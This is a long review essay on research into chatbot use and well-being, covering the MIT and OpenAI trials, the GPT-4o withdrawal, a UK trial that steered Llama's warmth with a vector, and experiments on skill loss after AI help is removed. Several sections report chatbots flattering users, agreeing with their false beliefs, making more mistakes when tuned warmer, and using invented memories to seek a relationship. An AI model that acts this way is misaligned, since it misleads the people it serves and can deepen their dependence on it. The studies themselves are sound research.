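The first analysis compared modes for a given amount of use, a weakness that may account for the change. The researchers assigned the mode at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and the mode could influence that choice. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness and is simply more fun. Among people who can only type, perhaps just the loneliest tenth talk for more than ten minutes a day, while among people with the engaging voice the loneliest three tenths do. If we compare only the people who talk that long, voice appears to protect against loneliness because the voice group includes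 less lonely people. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes only part of this bias. The example is plausible because Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

The revised result is more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that chatbot design is irrelevant. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference of around a fifth of a standard deviation but often miss a smaller one. Participants also averaged little more than the required five minutes a day with ChatGPT, so any difference in its manner had little time to take effect.

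### Why heavier use need not be the cause

In both versions, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month with worse scores, whatever their assigned condition. In the top deciles of users, socialising fell while dependence and problematic use rose. However, even the most active participant averaged less than half an hour a day.

The link is also fairly weak. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent with ChatGPT and change in socialising, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

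Heavy ChatGPT use and less socializing could go together even if ChatGPT had no effect on participants, or did them some good. Suppose Hannah had joined the trial and quarrelled with her sister on the tenth day. She would probably see less of her family that month and spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT. Adjusting for her answers from day one would not correct for this, because she gave them before the quarrel. Lonelier people may also use the chatbot more from the outset. Participants with fewer social contacts at the start did use it slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, too small to explain much.

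OpenAI's own data show how misleading it can be to judge the effects of voice from people who chose to use it. In the trial, which assigned voice at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice draws emotion out of people. Yet on the ordinary ChatGPT platform, where users choose, most signs of emotional use turned up three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. Phang and colleagues think it more likely that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

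The link between heavy use and bad outcomes may still be partly causal. If a lonely evening leads to an hour with ChatGPT, and that hour replaces a phone call, loneliness and use would each increase the other, and the correlation would look much the same. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, as in the second lottery of the Mindsurf trial. Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the MIT trial, similarly warned in *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people.

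### What a group without a chatbot adds

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, and they also socialised less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT comforted people and replaced their friends, because every participant used it. Loneliness and social life vary with the season and by chance, and people who sign up for a study in a bad month tend to feel better a month later anyway. Comparing the nine groups can't reveal an effect they all shared. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a group without ChatGPT among the things they would change.

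Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a larger French trial in which three researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the other half went about their lives as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and somewhat more depressed than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

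This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the MIT trial, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or not. It doesn't necessarily contradict the average fall in loneliness that the American participants reported, since they might also have improved more without ChatGPT.

The control group in the French trial had no daily task, so the harm may have come from a month of dwelling on personal matters rather than from the chatbot. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that some conversations may have prolonged rumination. A third group that wrote about the same matters in a diary could have separated these two explanations. Osmonbekov gives no figures for the size of the changes, and in a trial this large even a very small change can be statistically significant. The result comes from a working paper, so other researchers may still revise it.

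### A few users account for most emotional use

Averages can hide serious effects on a few people. To find such people, OpenAI examined conversations on its ordinary platform, where users chose their own topics. The number of conversations is given as over 4 million in the paper's original abstract, but as over 3 million in its main text and in the abstract of a later copy.

An AI model, not an employee, read the conversations and answered 25 questions about them, such as whether the user was seeking support, whether the user expressed affection, or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Its answers were yes, no or unsure, and OpenAI kept only these labels. This protects privacy, but researchers cannot go back to a surprising case to find out what was going on.

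OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that most conversations contained no sign of emotional involvement. To study the exceptions, the researchers picked out heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for speaking with ChatGPT aloud. They defined heavy users as people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They then followed for three months the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English.

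Even in this group, emotional use was concentrated among a small share of users. On most measures, most people showed signs of it in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a handful of users did so in more than half of their conversations. This is a reason to interpret the MIT trial cautiously. If only one participant in a hundred were vulnerable, each of the trial's nine groups would contain about one such person.

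The three months of records also give some evidence of whether the same people stay emotionally involved, which OpenAI's later weekly estimates cannot show. Among heavy users with at least two weeks of activity, signs of emotional involvement mostly held steady or became rarer, but in a small minority they became more frequent. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these people's lives caused the increase, because the platform records almost nothing about users' circumstances.

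OpenAI also surveyed users through a pop-up in November 2024 and received 4,076 answers, 1,743 of them from heavy voice users and the rest from a random sample of voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers could match about 400 people's answers to their conversations. ChatGPT used pet names in 11.2% of the conversations of people who strongly agreed that it was a friend, compared with 0.8% for people who strongly disagreed. This gap suggests that the labels reflect real differences in how users see ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether the pet names encouraged the friendship or the users had asked for them.

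Two of the survey questions became relevant nine months later, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's "personality". OpenAI had asked people whether they would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT for a while, and whether they would be upset if its personality changed significantly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer about personality was close to neutral, and slightly higher among heavy users.

### The argument that one good talk leads to another

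At the start and end of the 28-day trial, participants also said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how their answers changed.

| Daily conversations with ChatGPT | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
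| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

They use these figures to argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices of a listener steer later ones. On their account, most people do not go looking for comfort from a machine. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with a colleague, and gets a sympathetic reply. It is better than she expected, so she thinks more highly of the chatbot as a listener and goes back to it the next time she is upset, partly because it is available at two in the morning and will not judge her. Each return makes a human listener, who may be busy or tactless, seem like more trouble. Hannah's request for help with a letter to her sister would be a typical start.

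The evidence for the change in preference is stronger than the evidence for the link with heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, and the people given non-personal prompts serve as a comparison group because they used the same chatbot for the month. Personal talk therefore probably caused the shift. But the shift doesn't necessarily show dependence, since people usually become more willing to repeat something they liked, and a person can prefer an AI listener and still be able to call a friend.

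The worrying kind of path dependence also requires that people with the new preference actually turn to other people less. The same trial measured socialising, and in the revised analysis the kind of conversation had no detectable effect on it or on emotional dependence. Four weeks may be too short for a change in preference to affect a person's friendships. Still, the trial supports the claim that preferences change much better than the claim that people then turn to others less. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not track behaviour.

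*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, reports three further experiments with 1,951 people over a much shorter period. Participants recalled a recent emotional event and chose whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a human or an AI for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one of these two experiments and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

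People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had wanted an AI in the first place. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human, so the shift does not depend on an initial liking for machines. Those who had wanted a human were in a similar position to someone who may settle for a chatbot because no friend is awake. However, the human listeners were other participants, and preferring a chatbot to a stranger with five minutes to spare is different from preferring it to a close relative.

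Shi and colleagues propose requiring chatbots to tell users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and to suggest occasionally that they talk to a friend, a relative or a professional. A user who only wanted to complain about a colleague while fixing an email would get this notice without asking for it.

### OpenAI takes GPT-4o away, twice

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning users. Many discovered the change when they returned to an old conversation and got shorter, colder replies.

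The protests began within hours on Reddit and on X, where users posted under the tag #keep4o. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit the next day, one user told him that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI restored it to their menu within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

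Users described different losses. Some had lost a companion or partner with whom they had built private jokes and a shared history over months. Some had used GPT-4o to get through an illness or a bereavement and said that it had understood them as nobody else did. Novelists and role-players complained that the new model could not keep a character's voice consistent. Others had spent a long time tailoring their instructions to GPT-4o and no longer got the results they wanted.

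Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social-media posts from the campaign and found both practical reliance on the model and emotional attachment to it. She also found that the lack of choice was a major reason private complaints became a collective protest. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had treated its customers, and people can feel that kind of anger when an ordinary product is discontinued.

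On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back for subscribers who needed more time to move their work or who preferred its warmth, and that newer models now let users adjust the tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% of those active on a given day was probably several hundred thousand people. Most users also could not choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

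### Is grief a sign of dependence?

The users' distress was real, and it is good evidence of attachment. Some wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about GPT-4o as if a friend had died, which few people would do if they had only lost a convenient tool.

Grief does not by itself show dependence. People grieve for a dog, a childhood home or a favourite teacher even though they could manage without them. Jaime Banks, also at Syracuse, studied users of the companion app Soulmate after its owners shut it down in 2023. Some mourned their companion as they would a person, while others took the closure calmly or rebuilt the character on another service. Evidently, people can grieve after a shutdown and still cope well, while others who have just moved their habit elsewhere grieve little.

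A few days after the protests began, Altman proposed a more useful test when he wrote that it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. This matches the first half of the definition of dependence, but the protests provide almost no evidence about it, because most of the protesters did not want to stop. The people who kept paying for GPT-4o may have been dependent on it or may have thought it the better product, and either reason would have led them to sign the same petition.

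The withdrawal could have been a rare opportunity to study the other half of the definition, whether people had become less able to manage alone. A very large number of users lost the same model on the same day, without choosing the date. Researchers could have asked them over the following weeks how they slept, whether they rang their friends more or less, and whether the novelists could still write. Nobody seems to have published such a study. It would have had to allow for people losing only one version of ChatGPT, with its successor available in the same window. Someone who depended on having an AI to talk to could have carried on with GPT-5 and shown no sign of that dependence.

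This also makes the low figure from early 2026 hard to interpret. Nearly everyone had stopped choosing GPT-4o by then, which suggests that few people needed that particular model, but users may have relied on ChatGPT as much as before.

The first withdrawal was sudden, which probably also contributed to the grief. If a therapist closed her practice overnight without preparing her patients, many would be distraught, and their distress would be a poor guide to how many still needed her.

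## The UK trial of AI that seeks a relationship with its user

GPT-4o was warm and many of its users became attached to it, but their protests when it was replaced can't show that the warmth caused the attachment. They had chosen the model themselves, and it differed from its successor in many ways besides tone. A test would have to vary only a chatbot's warmth and randomly assign people to the different versions.

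Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute's interest in the subject goes back to the launch of GPT-4o. *Should AI systems behave like people?*, its study of whether the public wants AI to be more human-like, mentions GPT-4o's natural-sounding voice in the introduction.

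The trial varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) defines this trait as output that encourages users to treat the model as a social partner. In the trial this meant humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of a growing personal interest in the user. The cold versions of the chatbot were formal and stayed on topic.

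### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B by altering numbers inside the model while it was running, rather than by giving it a written instruction to be friendly. Meta publishes the model in a form that outsiders can modify.

Llama processes text in 80 successive layers. At each layer, every word or part of a word has a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text to the next layer. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. Some directions in that space go with recognisable traits of the output, such as its tone. A steering vector is one of these directions, and researchers apply it by simple addition:

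new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The dose, λ (lambda), is how much of the vector the researchers added to the model. At +1 they added the whole vector, which made the replies warmest. At −1 they subtracted it, which made the replies coldest, and at 0 they left the model unchanged.

To find the right vector, the researchers had AI models write thousands of test conversations, each with a warm reply and a cold one. If Hannah wrote that her sister would not speak to her, the warm reply might begin "Oh no, I was so hoping you two would make up", and the cold one "There are several ways to re-establish contact." A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. Llama's own parameters did not change.

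Written instructions control relationship-seeking less precisely than λ does, because a model may respond to "fairly warm" and "very warm" in almost the same way. The researchers had another AI model score replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. One unit of λ changed Llama's score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in written instructions changed GPT-4o's by 0.78 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83.

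Users can also override a model's instructions by asking it to behave differently. Someone with a cold chatbot might type "talk to me like we're close friends", and if the chatbot complied, that person would in effect have switched groups. In simulated conversations with requests like this, the scores of instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points and those of the steered model by less than 0.25, though with slightly stronger steering than the trial used. Llama without steering shifted about as easily as the instructed models. For this reason, the main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones and leave out the ordinary model. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the headline differences are between a warm chatbot and an unusually cold one that few companies would sell.

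### Twenty weekday conversations

The trial ran from April to June 2025 and enrolled 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers asked them to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five settings of λ, from −1 to +1. They also assigned each person a type of topic, either personal matters such as health, work and relationships, or debates about UK policy in which the chatbot argued for a proposal. For half the participants, the chatbot used summaries of their earlier conversations as a memory, and for the other half it started afresh each day.

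Another 1,506 people had a single conversation with the chatbot and answered questions again about a month later. Their answers help separate the effect of repeated use from that of a single use. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

About 91% of the participants who began the four weeks finished them, and dropout rates were similar across the versions of the chatbot. Dropouts are therefore a much smaller worry than in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

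### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A heavy smoker may get little pleasure from the fifteenth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to smoke it. Kirk and colleagues reason that dependence can develop when people keep wanting something they like less and less, so they measured both liking and wanting.

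The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' answers | Warm minus cold | Personal minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
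| Chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People liked the warm versions more but didn't find them more useful. The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about three points over the month, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cold versions.

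The trial is some of the best evidence that ratings of single answers mislead developers. A first-session rating would have overstated the warm chatbot's eventual lead almost threefold, though it would have correctly put the warm versions ahead, since they also led on the last day.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants marked how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week in every condition. The rise was slightly faster with warmer chatbots, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

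Most of the rise came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good. People are often a little sad on the last day of an evening class, even if they had begun to find it dull. The result fits an ordinary reaction to an ending about as well as it fits the idea that wanting grew as liking faded. That reaction would not explain why warmth made a difference, and the effect of warmth remains the stronger finding.

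Gausen told her audience that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", but the participants only said how likely they were to seek it. They were paid £12 an hour plus bonuses to come back each weekday, and they could not talk to the chatbot between sessions. The trial therefore could not show whether people would open the app unprompted, which is the plainest sign of wanting, or whether anyone had trouble stopping.

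The reliance score also needs careful interpretation because it combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. Hannah could act on advice about her sister the same evening, but she could do little with an argument about rail fares. Part of the large effect of personal topics on reliance may therefore be due to those conversations being easier to act on. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar concern that other scales devised by researchers can confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence.

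### Saying goodbye

The researchers added a small test of behaviour so that they wouldn't rely only on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either finish at once or say goodbye to the chatbot first. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money. After the month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice those in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% did so there.

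The goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so on average the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes, but it is unlikely to explain them all, because people who said goodbye had also reported far more separation distress (66 points, compared with 36 for those who didn't).

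Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress at separation from it rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants, both fell in 18%, and liking rose while distress fell in 14%. The remaining 23% liked the chatbot less but grew sadder about parting from it, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When the comparison is between a warm chatbot discussing personal topics and a cold one discussing politics, the estimate is one additional person for every 11.

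"Dependency" is too strong a word for this group. The main classification uses only the direction of each change, so it includes someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point. Some people would also meet both conditions by coincidence. Distress rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both. The actual figure was 23%, which means that liking and wanting still tended to move together. Because the versions were randomly assigned, the extra cases in the warm groups do count as evidence, but only of a mild shift in feeling.

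Sadness at parting, or separation distress, is also only one of the four functions psychologists require before they call a bond attachment. According to an article from Harvard, Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show signs of all four, drawing partly on a study of 14 Replika users. The review of 12 studies that Dolan describes finds such evidence insufficient. The UK trial provides good evidence that warmth increases separation distress, in a sample far larger than 14. Its questions also covered something close to turning to the chatbot in trouble, but it did not test whether anyone used the chatbot as a secure base from which to face the rest of life.

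### A better mood, but no better health

Participants who discussed personal topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. The warm versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this advantage faded over the weeks.

The researchers combined questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being into a score for emotional health, and questions about loneliness and social contact into a score for social health. After a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) and no detectable difference to social health (0.04). The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues stress that people got no lasting benefit from the warmer chatbot, but it also did them no measurable harm.

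People who talked about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This comparison helps interpret the French trial, which could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of dwelling on personal matters. In the UK trial, both groups had the same chatbot and routine, so the difference must come from the topic or from how the chatbot handled it. The personal conversations may not have been harmful, since the personal group was doing about as well as people who had a single conversation, while the policy group was doing better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations took up time that could have been better spent, though they note that the comparison with single-conversation participants was not randomized.

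Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference. People noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's recall at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. Those whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their health. The warm versions seemed more personal even without memory, which may be why adding it made so little difference.

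A month with a warm chatbot also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, although most still did not believe it. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

The trial found that the effects of making the chatbot warmer increased up to a point and then declined. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that gushing emotion and invented memories put users off. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

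To see where commercial products fall on this curve, the researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on the same 1-to-10 scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched Llama at λ = 0.28. The researchers took this to mean that ordinary assistants had moved close to the dose with the greatest effect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes major companies as still designing their chatbots to be warmer.

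The trend looks reliable, but the position on the curve is less certain. A λ of 0.28 is about halfway between an unsteered Llama and the peak, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.39. That estimate comes from one AI model's scores for single replies, whereas the curve comes from people who talked to a chatbot for weeks. A newer model with the same score may write far better than Llama, which is small by current standards, and people might grow more attached to it.

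A company therefore cannot judge the risk by looking for chatbots that seem excessive, because users tend to reject those on their own. The versions that produced the most attachment were also the ones people found most pleasant, so complaints about them would be rare.

### Warmth, flattery and what came after

The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On standard tests of sycophancy, the steered model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Retraining models to sound warmer can have a similar effect. In experiments that the Oxford Internet Institute describes, five models retrained this way made 10 to 30% more mistakes on matters such as medical advice and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed upset. Participants in the UK trial may therefore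 have grown attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

The closest follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), tested flattery directly in five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. After the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. Most people who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

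The lower satisfaction is a harm that the UK trial did not detect. The two results are compatible, since a person can see as many friends as before, and report feeling no lonelier on a questionnaire, while finding those friends less rewarding than a chatbot that always agrees. But the second project is not an independent replication, because it varied a different trait and researchers from Oxford and the AI Security Institute took part in both. Nobody seems to have repeated the UK trial with another model.

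The trial also cannot show what happens to the heaviest users, because it studied a cross-section of the public in short sessions over four weeks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, includes people who declared their love for the assistant and were distressed by limits on conversation length. A trial of 2,000 ordinary adults would include few such people.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users for longer, surveying 1,182 active users of the companion app Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and the data were consistent with the explanation that these users had less contact with other people. However, users chose for themselves whether to use the app, so a divorce or a move to a new city could have caused both the reduced contact and the chatbot use. Of the 439, 108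 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether, but nearly two thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and their habits may have been different.

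## Experiments on giving up once AI help is removed

Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people sadder to part from it, but they did not test whether those people coped any worse afterwards. Other teams have tested this by taking an assistant away. They used fractions, reading passages and computer code instead of family quarrels because right answers are easier to count in those tasks.

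*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

### Fifteen fraction problems

Suppose Daniel takes part in the first experiment, which lasts about 13 minutes and pays $2.60. He is randomly assigned to the AI group. He reads on the welcome page that ChatGPT will help him with the problems but won't be available for some of them, and that his pay does not depend on his score.

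In one experiment, participants work through fifteen fraction problems, the first twelve with GPT-5 open in a sidebar. The researchers have already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so for the first problem, 3/5 + 1/4, a participant can type "answer?" and copy 17/20 into the box. The problems get harder until each one takes three steps. Participants who enter a wrong answer see the correct one, and they can skip any problem by pressing a button. After the twelfth problem, the sidebar disappears. The first of the three remaining problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, is identical to the fifth, which participants did with help. A control group works through the same fifteen problems without an assistant.

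The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment, when nobody had help. A skipped problem counts as unsolved.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

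The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, including a few who failed an attention check. If the AI group had the same share of such people, about 44 of them stayed in the analysis. If those 44 had solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and there would be no gap. This is an extreme assumption, but a milder one would still shrink the gap considerably.

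Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped only people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it before the last three problems. The AI group therefore could not have done worse merely because something vanished from the screen.

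With these changes, the gap in problems solved fell to 6 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start. However, the researchers still encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, which could account for part of a gap this small.

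In the third experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, five with GPT-5 available and three without. The control group almost never skipped a question, while the AI group skipped 8% of them. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips, because that is too fast to have read the texts.

### Giving up, or just less practice?

Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence and suggest two causes. After ten minutes of instant answers, working out a fraction by hand may feel slower and more tiresome than before. People who have solved none of the problems themselves also have no evidence that they can, so they may give up sooner. The experiments did not test either explanation.

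A lack of practice would be a simpler explanation for much of the result. By the end, a control participant had already tried (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 once and had seen the solution if he got it wrong, whereas Daniel may have only pasted the answer. Skipping also explains only part of the difference in problems solved. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group in the first experiment solved about 71% and the control group about 83%.

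Someone who skips a problem under these conditions may not have lost much persistence either. Participants were paid the same whatever they did, and the researchers had told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. After losing a tool that did the work, a person may reasonably decide that the last three fraction problems aren't worth the trouble, and still work hard later that day at something that matters to them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they could not say whether the effect lasts even an hour.

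### People who ask for answers and people who ask for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5.

| How people used GPT-5 | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, for comparison | – | 77% | 7% |

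People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may not come from the kind of help they got. Those who asked for answers may have cared least about fractions, and might have skipped more problems at the end even without GPT-5. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which supports the idea that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints avoids it, but doesn't rule out a difference in motivation.

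The results of the people who ignored GPT-5 suggest this sort of self-selection. They solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had any help from an AI. Ignoring GPT-5 is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably abler or more determined to begin with, and three easy problems were too crude a test to identify them. People who asked for answers probably also differed in these ways from those who asked for hints.

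### Turkish pupils with two kinds of chatbot

Researchers have to assign answers or hints at random to separate the effect of the help from differences between the people who choose it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. One group practised mathematics with an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a version with the same underlying model, GPT-4, but with input from teachers and instructions to guide pupils with hints, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. The difference between the two AI versions corresponds roughly to Nadler's distinction between handing over a solution and equipping the person.

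| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's grades, so a fall of 17% is not 17 points out of 100. During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot tried to use it as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch", and then did worse alone than pupils who had never had a chatbot.

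This is much stronger evidence that the form of the help matters than Liu's experiment gave by comparing people who used the AI in different ways. It is less clear that withholding answers made the difference, because the hint version also had the teachers' input, and some of its advantage may have come from better mathematics.

The hint version protected pupils from harm but did not teach them more. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that these pupils got far more practice problems right than the control group but only matched it on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have wrongly rated both chatbots a success.

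### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library (ready-made code) that helps a Python program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All of them could search the web, and all took a quiz afterward without AI.

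The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, where both researchers worked, gives the other group's average as 67%, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The largest difference in quiz scores was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out each one themselves.

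Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had worked.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
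| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who kept asking the assistant to check and repair their work scored lowest on the quiz, even though they sent more questions than most and took the longest. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score. The seven people who asked only about concepts did as well as people without AI and finished slightly sooner.

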